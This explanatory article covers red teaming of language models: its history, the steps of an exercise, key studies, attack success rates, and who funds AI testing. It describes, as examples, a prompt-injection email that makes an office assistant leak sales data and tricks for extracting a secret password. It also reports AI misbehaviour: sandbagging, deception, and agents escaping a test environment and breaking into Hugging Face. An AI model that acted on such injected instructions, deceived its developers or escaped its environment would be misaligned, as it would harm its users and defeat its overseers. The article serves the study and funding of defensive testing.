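# Red teaming of AI systems: who funds it, who benefits, and whether it reduces harm or serves control

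## What red teaming a language model involves

Red teaming means testing a system by using it as an adversary or a careless user would, to find harmful or unwanted behaviour before anyone else does. A language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which has learned from large amounts of text to answer in text, so most of the work is typing things in and reading what comes back. A tester might try to make a chatbot insult somebody, reveal a private phone number or give instructions for a weapon. The developer then tries to change the model, or the software around it, so that the same attempt fails next time. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) defines red teaming as looking for ways in which the system doesn't work as intended and then finding fixes, and much of the argument about red teaming concerns the fixes.

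### Where the term comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military with coining the term and traces the red to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in Cold War exercises. In both accounts, some of an army's own people played the enemy so that the army could find weaknesses in its plans. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon and the CIA set up permanent units to argue against their colleagues' beliefs, and military red teams now test assumptions as well as defences.

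Red teaming spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began sending red teams against classified systems. A security red team may send phishing emails or impersonate an employee as well as attack the software, because a real intruder would. Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018. In 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published red-teaming work on models that generate text or images. This part of the history comes from *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research institute Data & Society and the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance.

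The term "AI red teaming" entered US federal policy in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined it as an organised effort to find "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system by testing it, often under controlled conditions and together with the developer. Under this definition, dedicated teams usually use adversarial methods to look for flaws such as discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour and ways the system could be misused. Gillespie and colleagues note that the order is no longer in force, but Majumdar and colleagues still use almost the same wording as their working definition.

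People who came to AI from security tend to dislike this wide definition. One of them told Singh and colleagues that much of what AI companies call red teaming is ordinary pre-release checking, whereas red teams exist for "the stuff you haven't considered". OpenAI partly conceded this in its report on GPT-4, where for simplicity it called people doing several kinds of stress test "red teamers". Companies and regulators nonetheless now generally use the wide definition.

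### One exercise, step by step

Singh and colleagues concluded from 26 interviews and observation at three public events that most red teaming exercises on generative AI follow four steps. An organiser assembles people, gives them access to the system, invites them to elicit bad behaviour, and analyses the results to mitigate the problems they found.

All of these must be preceded by what CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, calls a threat model, which describes the system, what could go wrong with it, and who would be involved. One of CSET's examples is an office assistant built on a language model that can read, write and send emails and see private company data. An outsider might email it hidden instructions, which it would follow by sending the data out. Once the company has written this down, it knows which tests are fair and what counts as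 a failure, but it has also decided what to overlook. Testers who spend two weeks on malicious emails will learn little about whether the assistant might wreck the company's servers at the request of a well-meaning employee.

For the first step, the organiser of this exercise would want somebody who knows this kind of attack, which security people call prompt injection, and somebody who knows how staff use their email. The second step, access, can mean anything from the public product to a back end without filters, and the choice affects what the results show. If a tester breaks the bare model, a filter in the finished product might still catch the flaw. Failing to break the finished product doesn't show that the model underneath is sound.

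The tester then attacks the system, for example by writing an email that looks like an invoice but contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward the latest sales forecast. If the assistant ignores the instruction, the tester might reword it as a notice from the IT department, and if that fails too, split it across two messages. The tester uses each reply to decide what to try next. The weakness being tested is fundamental, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it processes through the same channel. A security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that text from a user can pass for an instruction from whoever runs the system.

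The software keeps a log. According to CSET, the most complete logs contain every prompt and response, and sometimes the timing and settings of the run. A person or program labels each response as acceptable or unacceptable.

A single successful attack is only anecdotal evidence. A responsible AI practitioner told Singh and colleagues that coworkers object to basing a policy on one example, so people look for similar cases, check whether they form a pattern, and measure how common it is. He distinguished this measurement from red teaming itself: "Nobody is using the red team to prove a system is safe."

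Responses to the finding vary widely. Often the cheapest fix is outside the model. The company could strip hidden text from incoming mail, or have a person confirm every message the assistant wants to send to an outsider. It could add the successful prompts to a filter's training examples. It could also fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further on chosen examples. Training a new one from scratch costs millions of dollars, which a red-team finding seldom justifies. If the finding is serious enough, the developer may delay or narrow a release. This matters most when it plans to publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The developer may also include the finding as a figure in the system card, a report published with the model that describes its tests and safeguards.

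A red team's findings may also lead to no changes. Outside testers told Singh and colleagues that companies rarely let them know what had changed as a result of their work. One had heard that his prompts might help update the safety filters, but he never learned whether they did. Majumdar and colleagues write that red teaming becomes a performance without a process for tracking findings and checking the repairs. Critics make the same charge when they call it security theatre. Even a willing company has a harder job than it would with ordinary software, because a language model has no equivalent of a patch that permanently fixes a flaw.

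### Crowds, experts and machines

Red teaming can be manual, with people writing the attacks, or automated, with another program writing them. The people may be experts, chosen because they understand how models fail or know a field such as medicine well enough to spot a dangerous answer. They may also be a large crowd of volunteers or workers paid small sums. Two studies from 2022 set the pattern for crowdsourced and automated red teaming, and people still cite both.

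*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic recruited 324 US crowdworkers, nearly all of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to "make the AI behave badly". The company paid them between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations and deliberately left the definition of harm to them. At each turn the model offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. Offering two replies doubled the chance of catching a harmful one and produced pairs of better and worse answers for training. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

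The workers didn't know which of twelve models they were testing. The models came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types. The first type was a plain language model. The second was given a prompt with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The third used rejection sampling, which meant it generated sixteen answers and showed only the two that a scoring model judged least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that a scoring model rates highly. That scoring model is itself trained on people's choices.

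Across 38,961 attacks, the RLHF models became harder to break as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to break at every size, but partly because they were evasive, which may frustrate users. The prompted models were not significantly harder to break than the plain ones. This was surprising because the company's earlier tests with fixed questions had shown prompting to be effective, and it is a reasonable argument for using attackers who can adapt.

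About 80% of the attacks came from about 50 people, a weakness that affects every number drawn from the data. Some workers also saved time by reusing a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another and changing only the group and the first letter.

Earlier the same year, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, described a way to red team a model without human testers. One model writes a question, the target model answers it, and a classifier, a smaller model trained for the purpose, labels the answer as offensive or not. The target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and the same underlying model wrote the questions. The researchers gave it the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and had it continue the list. Of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

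They then used these failures to generate harder questions. In the most aggressive version, they trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive reply it drew and penalizing it for straying too far from its earlier way of writing. With the penalty at its weakest, more than 40% of the questions succeeded, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", in questions such as what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. This tendency to repeat one successful approach is called mode collapse, and *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) lists it among the ongoing problems of automated attacks.

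The automated method found failures that people had missed. In a comparison set of questions written by paid human adversaries, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the simplest automated method. So the automated method found many innocent questions that still drew offensive answers, and ordinary users are likely to ask questions like these. The researchers also traced some failures to a cause. For example, one offensive joke appeared hundreds of times in the training data, and they recommended deleting it.

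The models in both studies are long obsolete, so the percentages can't be used to judge current ones, but the study designs are still in use. CSET's survey of 23 red-teaming tools, written after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, gives a fair idea of the tools testers had at the start of 2026. Some run a fixed set of prompts against a model. Others, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute, provide a framework for testers to build their own tests. Several use one AI system to attack another. More than half use an AI system to score the answers, and none of the 23 explicitly provided for scoring by people. The survey found no discussion in the tools' documentation of how reliable the AI scorers are.

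Developers still use human experts alongside automated red teaming, particularly for subjects such as biological weapons. Full exercises are expensive, so some developers save them for major releases. Practitioners whom Singh and colleagues interviewed in 2023 saw automation as a complement to human testers. In 2024 Anthropic warned that automated attacks might be less novel and creative than human ones, but models have improved so much since then that this may no longer be true.

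### The attack success rate

The most common measure in red teaming is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the tester was looking for. If 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate is 2%.

An attack that works only 2% of the time will probably succeed if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attacker might make fifty attempts in an afternoon. With *p* = 0.02, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. After 228 attempts, the chance passes 99%.

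Real attempts are rarely independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Suppose all fifty attempts reword one trick, and there is a 2% chance that the model falls for it every time and a 98% chance that it never does. The chance of at least one success is then still 2%. The questions about invisibility came close to this case, since their rate of over 40% mostly reflected one weakness measured many times. Attackers also differ in skill. If half of them have no chance and the other half succeed 4% of the time, the average is still 2%, but a randomly chosen attacker with fifty tries gets through about 44% of the time instead of 64%. A data set in which about 50 people wrote most of the attacks can hide much of this variation.

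By contrast, a tester who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. Perez and colleagues also found that one offensive reply made further ones in the same conversation more likely. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, the next person hardly needs luck. How quickly the developer notices then matters more than the original success rate.

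Two attack success rates are comparable only if the attacks, the number of tries and the judge were the same. A fall from 10% to 5% between two versions of a model may mean that the newer one resists attacks better, but it may equally reflect weaker attackers or a more lenient scorer. Researchers were still working out what should count as a success in 2026, as the title of *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) indicates. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a study based on 22 interviews with people who make or use red-teaming data, finds that most research focuses on benchmarks and success rates and neglects how people define and create the data behind them. The success rate also doesn't measure how often ordinary users meet bad behaviour, since testers try to provoke it and most users don't.

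### Capability evaluations, bug bounties and audits

People often confuse red teaming with similar tests, such as capability evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as break into a computer or plan a biology experiment, whether or not anyone attacks it. If a model provides a poison recipe when asked but the recipe is wrong, its safeguards have failed even though it has shown little capability. Researchers sometimes call capability evaluations red teaming. In 2023 the RAND Corporation had people play attackers planning a biological attack, some with a language model and some without, and compared the plans. RAND called this a red-team study, but it was at least as much a capability evaluation, because its purpose was to find out how much the model added to what was already on the internet.

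A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Google and Facebook had made bounties a normal part of software security by the early 2010s. The company pays for results, not time, and the outsiders choose where to look, so they may leave dull but dangerous parts of a system unexamined. A red team works to a brief, so its organiser can assign it to those parts.

An auditor judges an organisation against a law or standard for people who need to rely on the verdict, so the auditor must have no conflicts of interest with the organisation. Red teamers usually aim to help the organisation they test. According to Singh and colleagues, red teaming traditionally requires independence of mind, meaning a willingness to think what the organisation would rather not. Red teamers can have that while on its payroll, at least in principle. But red teaming is not a formal mechanism of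 accountability, and completing an exercise is not equivalent to passing an audit.

### What "harm reduction" and "control" mean

Ganguli and colleagues mention reducing harms in their title, but they measured the text that models produced. A fall in bad outputs shows a change in the model, not necessarily less harm to people. Harm reduction, in the sense needed to judge red teaming, means that fewer people are defrauded, poisoned, harassed or misled into a bad decision. Public health uses the phrase in a related sense, for measures that lower the damage from a risky behaviour without requiring people to stop, such as needle exchanges for people who inject drugs.

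In the dispute over red teaming, "control" means the power to decide what a model will do for its users and who may judge that decision. (Researchers also use the word for a separate subject, the technical study of how to restrain AI systems that nobody can trust.) Some people in the industry worry that red teaming serves this kind of control. A practitioner at one company told Singh and colleagues that he disliked calling content tests red teaming because "it does cast our users as the adversary".

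A new filter can give a company more control over what people may ask without preventing any harm, for instance when the blocked answer is easy to find with a web search. Other fixes can prevent harm without restricting users, such as one that stops an AI office assistant from leaking its user's emails.

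## Who pays for red teaming and what each payer gains

The company that built a model usually pays for its red teaming and sees the results first. Donors also fund many outside testers, governments run their own testing institutes, and investors back firms that sell tests and filters. Most prices are secret, but public figures show that the market for outside testing was small until 2026 and that money has started to come in quickly.

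### Developers

A developer that pays for its own red team gets information it can act on before customers use the system. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) describes a cycle of testing and fixing before the release decision. The findings go first to the people who make that decision, and the company chooses how much to include in the system card.

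Testing also helps a developer keep promises it has made to governments. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that many leading companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, which include pledges to support external red teaming. It adds that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act requires an independent assessment in some cases. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Such commitments give a company a reason to buy an outside test even if it expects to learn nothing from it.

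Developers generally don't publish what their in-house red teams cost. More is known about outside work, although the sums are often missing there too. In 2024 Anthropic offered to fund evaluations built by others, The Stack reported in *Anthropic dangles funding to build valuation tools for AI model safety*. A successful applicant would build a pilot in a few weeks, and Anthropic would then either scale up the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished product. Anthropic said the evaluations could go to governments, researchers and other labs. The Stack couldn't tell whether Anthropic would absorb the products and offer them to its own customers or let a wider market develop around them.

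Two years later, CNBC (2026) reported that staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic's offices, testing its safeguards and assessing whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said that it would fund Accenture's contribution directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". CNBC did not report the amount.

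### Payment in kind

Some of the best-known testers won't take developers' money. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. It has accepted no funding from AI companies but uses what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the fragments of text by which companies bill for the use of a model, so METR gets free use of products that would otherwise be expensive to run for days at a time, though nobody has published what those tokens are worth.

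The developer can get concrete benefits in return. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week exercise in early 2026 in which one of its staff red teamed part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, also found new vulnerabilities. METR's *Featured Research* lists the Anthropic exercise among work for which the organisation accepts no compensation. Donors therefore paid for most of the labour, and two of the richest startups in the world learned about weaknesses in their own defences. METR also learned things that it could not have found out from the public product.

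The newest arrangements extend this exchange. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic has given the six researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of its own risk assessment teams. METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of confidential information. By contrast, SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, carries out limited reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results, so Anthropic is the only guaranteed reader.

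On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the agreements in detail. Apollo is sending six people to work within OpenAI for four months. It will study whether the company's models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice, and publish two reports. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside a model while OpenAI trains it. OpenAI says these assessments complement its own safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The outside work therefore contributes to a document that OpenAI needs anyway.

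Developers have also traded safety tests. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* summarises. Anthropic judged two of OpenAI's reasoning models to be at least as well aligned as its own, but saw "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models respected the order of priority among instructions well but were weaker against jailbreaks. Each company got a close examination by a rival with the staff and equipment to do it well. The embarrassment was limited because both companies had already released newer models when the results appeared and could say that these had improved.

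Google gained something different when AVERI tested its Gemini model under a "double-blind" design. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the two sides first approved the code that would run in a sealed computing environment, then put AVERI's encrypted prompts and Google's model weights into it. This kept the questions hidden from Google and the weights hidden from AVERI. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. It then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini. Google gained an outside assessment that it didn't have to share, and AVERI kept a set of questions that Google can't train its next model to answer.

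### Prizes and bounties

Like a bug bounty, a prize pays only for results. When OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, it offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new vulnerabilities in them, through a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) lists the problems the company was looking for: reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task properly), sandbagging (doing worse on a test than the model could), deception, data leaks through the model's tools, and tampering with its written reasoning.

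The contest rules required flaws that nobody had reported, which kept OpenAI from paying for what it already knew but also excluded many familiar harms. OpenAI said that "every new issue found can become a reusable test". A winning entry is worth more to the company than the repair of one flaw, because OpenAI can run the same attack against every later model at almost no cost. OpenAI can do less to fix the models used in the contest, because their licence lets anyone copy and modify them, and OpenAI can't revoke the copies or add safeguards to them, as Weedon notes.

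The half-million-dollar prize pool is small for red teaming. METR's job postings have offered salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, so the pool would have paid one senior researcher for about a year. A contest attracts many more people, most of them unpaid. But somebody at the company has to read every entry, including the wrong ones, and the sponsor can't tell an entrant to spend another month on a promising lead.

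Bounties for dangerous subjects tend to be smaller and more private. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first "universal" jailbreak of its ChatGPT agent, a single prompt that would get it to answer all ten questions in a biology and chemistry set. Participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Secrecy is easy to justify when someone finds a working way to extract information about weapons, but it also means that only the company learns how the attempts went.

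### Philanthropies and wealthy individuals

METR doesn't charge the companies it tests, so it relies on donors to pay its staff. These include the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and several funds that pool money from smaller givers. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the funding totalled about $38 million for a joint project with RAND, a research institute, to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, and about $17 million of it was for METR.

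METR has since raised much more money. In August 2026 it said that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which CNBC compares with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024, the figure in METR's most recent tax filing. The increase is real, but the two figures are not directly comparable because donors may pay out commitments over several years. For example, METR's share of the Audacious grant, announced in October 2024, was larger than all the contributions it reported for that year. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was still looking for funding for all three of its main workstreams (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring).

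The new commitments will pay for studies of what agents can do on their own, risk assessments, incident investigations, and tests of systems meant to catch misbehaving agents. METR will also track recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones. It is unclear whether METR can spend $71 million quickly. It had 20 employees when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it in early 2024, and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the shortage is of talent, not money.

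Unlike developers, donors to METR don't receive private findings. They get the same published reports as everyone else, and the satisfaction of having paid for something they think the world needs. They also gain influence over which risks receive attention, without having to interfere with any report, because an organisation that studies loss of control will grow if donors worry about it, and one that studies something else may not.

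METR says in *Why donate?* that it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, has accepted such donations. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. All of this money came as unrestricted donations, and the companies themselves gave nothing. The policy rules out any funding that would give the funder editorial control or forbid an area of research. As of early November 2026, Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations, though it may do so in future if it discloses this publicly.

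The two percentages add up to 38%, a large share of Transluce's income to come from the staff of just two companies. The share that comes from AI wealth could be larger still, because Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there at the time of the gift. Someone who left Anthropic and then donated some of their stock would not appear in the 32%. The policy also omits total revenue, so readers can't convert the percentages into dollars. Still, few organisations in the field publish anything comparable, and without this disclosure it would be much harder to discuss whether such gifts influence findings.

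The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that it funds Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. OpenAI called in Redwood and METR in summer 2026, after its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for that investigation.

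Coefficient Giving also supports organisations that run capability evaluations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a general grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 to Epoch, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI and runs difficult mathematics tests for models. The equivalent grant eighteen months earlier was $8.5 million. Coefficient Giving's own *Capability evaluations are not on track* calls the science underdeveloped and says that researchers don't yet know how improvements made after the main training run will affect a model's performance. A philanthropy can fund that kind of basic work for years, which a developer with a release date has less reason to do.

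Much more money may be coming. Stan reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that wealth from AI will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. The projection covers all giving, of which AI testers would receive only a small part, and it depends on OpenAI and Anthropic completing their planned stock market listings. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on the value of those companies. If their shares did badly, the budgets of the people who check them might shrink too, possibly just when the companies were most tempted to cut corners.

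### Pooled money from the industry

The industry has its own fund, which is somewhere between a purchase and a donation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body, in 2023. That year they and several philanthropies started its AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million for independent research, including evaluations and red teaming. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran the fund at first. The donors gain better test methods that all of them can use, and no single company picks the researcher who examines its model.

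Koivula and Tlaie propose to build on this with a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each large company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025, capital spending at the top companies ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have contributed roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what a large listed company pays its financial auditors. The smallest contribution for a single year would match the AI Safety Fund's initial funding. Contributions would grow automatically with the industry.

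Under this arrangement, a developer would still get an assessment for its money but could no longer choose a lenient assessor or drop a harsh one. Anthropic has said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, which suggests that at least one company could accept losing that power.

### Governments

Governments pay for testing partly because they don't want to depend on what companies tell them. In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into a frontier AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute later that year and is now the AI Security Institute. It tests models with its own staff and also funds other organizations, including METR. In the United States, Congress made up to $10 million available in 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Both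 sums date from the institutes' early days and are a poor guide to their current budgets.

These sums were small compared with the industry's spending. A company with capital spending of $100 billion a year spends $10 million in about 53 minutes and £100 million (around $125 million at the time) in about eleven hours. The comparison isn't quite fair, because capital spending goes mostly on data centres and chips, and a test doesn't need its own data centre. The right comparison would be with what developers spend on testing, but they don't disclose it.

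A government institute with a small budget can have someone else do the testing. In 2025 the US institute made an agreement with Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the two would design tests together in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, and developers could then have Scale run them. The government would get data for its standards and policies without having to build what Scale called a costly and time-consuming testing operation. Scale would get new business and the right to call itself the institute's first independent evaluator. Developers perhaps gained the most, because the tests were voluntary and those who took them could choose whether to let the government see the results.

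Other governments fund narrower work. The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, pays METR to advise on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. The contract provides a small part of METR's income. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini with its own private set of prompts to see what harmful content the model would produce in a Singaporean setting. A developer in California has little commercial reason to write a test like that, which is a good argument for public funding even where private budgets are far larger.

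Governments can also create a market for testing without paying for the tests. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has proposed that governments license "independent verification organizations", which would test whether companies meet safety criteria. A bill in Congress includes the proposal, and California's governor signed two bills based on it in September 2026, with the support of Anthropic and OpenAI. Licensing costs the state very little, but it doesn't determine who pays the testers. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that testers who depend on AI labs for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff" if no government supervised them.

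### Investors and security companies

Venture investors have begun betting that AI testing will be profitable. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well models perform tasks in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, and CNBC reports that it has grown this year from eight employees to about 30. Irregular, which tests how well models can carry out and resist cyberattacks, announced in 2025 that it had raised $80 million from investors led by the venture firms Sequoia and Redpoint. These investors don't need to see any findings to benefit, because their shares will gain value if developers, or the many companies that use AI, come to regard outside testing as a normal expense.

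The $40 million for Vals and the $71 million for METR fund different things. Vals mostly helps customers find out whether a model is good at their kind of work. Only some of this testing concerns safety, and hardly any of it is red teaming in the sense of an attack. The Vals funding does show that private capital goes most readily to tests that somebody will pay for repeatedly.

Larger companies have preferred to buy testing firms outright. Cisco announced in 2024 that it would buy Robust Intelligence, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks did the same with Protect AI and Check Point with Lakera. All three buyers sell computer security to other businesses. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes a popular open-source tool for testing applications built on language models. None of the four announcements gave a price.

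Security companies gain from offering both red teaming and protection because each helps sell the other. If a scan finds a dozen ways to make a customer's chatbot leak data, the same vendor can sell the customer a filter that blocks them. The customer may well need the filter, but the vendor earns more from alarming findings than from reassuring ones. A tester paid by the developer faces roughly the opposite pressure. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is different because OpenAI makes models itself. It gains engineers and a product for its business customers, and people who use Promptfoo to compare models from several companies will now be using a tool owned by one of those companies.

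### How a game becomes a dataset

When Check Point bought Lakera, it also got the data produced by players of a free online game called Gandalf. Lakera released the game in 2023, when it was a small Swiss startup. The player chats with a language model that has been given a secret password and tries to get the model to reveal it. At the first level, asking is enough. At the next, the model has instructions to keep the password secret, and later levels add further defences, such as a filter that blocks any reply containing the password. Players soon learn to ask for the password backwards, or for a poem whose lines begin with its letters.

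Gandalf's design solves an expensive problem in red teaming, which is deciding whether an attack has worked. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, people had to rate every conversation, and raters cost money and disagree. In Gandalf, the player types the password, which is either right or wrong. Each correct guess marks the messages before it as a successful attack, and the level shows which defences that attack got past. Failed attempts are also useful, because a series of them from one player shows how a person changes tactics after a refusal. Lakera says it has collected tens of millions of attack attempts this way.

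Lakera used what it learned to improve its commercial product, a filter that sits between users and a company's language model and looks for attacks. It has released small samples of the players' prompts for research and kept the rest. The players were entertained and may have learned how easily these systems break. Lakera gained a collection of prompts that a competitor would need years and a popular game of its own to match, and that a buyer could acquire along with the company's staff and software.

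Everyone who plays Gandalf is trying to extract a secret word, so the data contains many tricks for doing that but few examples of other harms, such as conversations that encourage somebody to harm themselves. Players also copy solutions from one another, which inflates the count, as reused templates did in Anthropic's experiment with crowdworkers. And someone playing a game may give up much sooner than someone trying to steal from a bank.

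Gray Swan, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, gets around some of these problems by running public contests with cash prizes and a wider range of targets. A 2025 contest it ran with backing from the UK's AI Security Institute drew 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Such contests serve several payers. The sponsor learns how its models compare with others under heavy attack, the organiser gains data and a reputation, and the government institute sees far more attacks than its own staff could write.

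| Payer | What it buys | Who receives the findings | What the payer gains | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, through in-house teams | Attacks and tests before release | Staff who decide on fixes and releases; the public sees what the system card includes | Time to repair flaws, and evidence for the system card | Generally undisclosed |
| Developers, through contractors | Tests of safeguards and behaviour, such as Faculty's work at Anthropic | The developer; terms for publication vary | Outside expertise, and progress on public commitments | Anthropic's payment to Accenture undisclosed |
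| Developers, through access and free tokens | Reviews by nonprofits such as METR | The developer, and often the public after redactions | Findings and credibility without a fee | Value of the tokens undisclosed |
| Developers, through prizes and bounties | New vulnerabilities and jailbreaks | The developer; some contests also publish results | Reusable tests, and payment only for success | $500,000 for gpt-oss; $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent |
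| Philanthropies and individuals | Salaries and research at nonprofits | The public and the companies tested | Work on the risks they care about | METR about $71 million in commitments; Redwood $36 million; Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026; Transluce gives percentages only |
| The industry's pooled fund | Independent research on testing | Researchers and the companies | Shared methods | A little over $10 million at the start |
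| Governments | Their own institutes, grants and advice | Officials, and sometimes the public | Knowledge that doesn't come from the companies, and a basis for standards | UK £100 million at the start; US up to $10 million in 2024; METR's British grant and EU contract undisclosed |
| Venture investors | Shares in testing companies | The testing company's customers | A return if testing becomes routine | Vals AI $40 million; Irregular $80 million |
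| Security companies and OpenAI, as acquirers | Testing firms with their tools, staff and attack data | The acquirer and its customers | Products to sell, and data that competitors lack | No prices in the announcements for Robust Intelligence, Protect AI, Lakera or Promptfoo |

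## Who does the testing and which harms they look for

A red team can report only the problems its members think to look for and can recognise. One participant in the study by Singh and colleagues, a community college student from a small town in India, asked a chatbot about the town and got an answer with nothing specific to the place. Anybody who had lived there would have seen that the answer was empty, but a tester in California would probably have found it plausible.

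Testers disagree about whose knowledge matters most. An expert on AI governance complained to Singh and colleagues that big developers outsource the work to "people you pick off the street", and asked why anyone should trust the results. A doctor who also researches machine learning objected that many papers test medical models on exam questions, which don't reflect the practice of medicine. Both can be right, because different failures take different expertise to find. It usually takes a security specialist to make a model leak its owner's data, and a doctor to notice a treatment that sounds right but isn't. Either of them may miss an insult to a group they don't belong to. One security practitioner said he was really hard to offend and had no idea how to design safeguards for people who aren't white, middle-class, middle-aged men.

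### Staff, experts, crowds and volunteers

Employees know the system well and have secure jobs. But Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request or speak publicly about what they find, and that few have the training in languages, history or law they would need to judge harms outside their own experience. A red teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) said that people who know how the developers trained a model tend to attack it where the developers expect, and so run into the defences.

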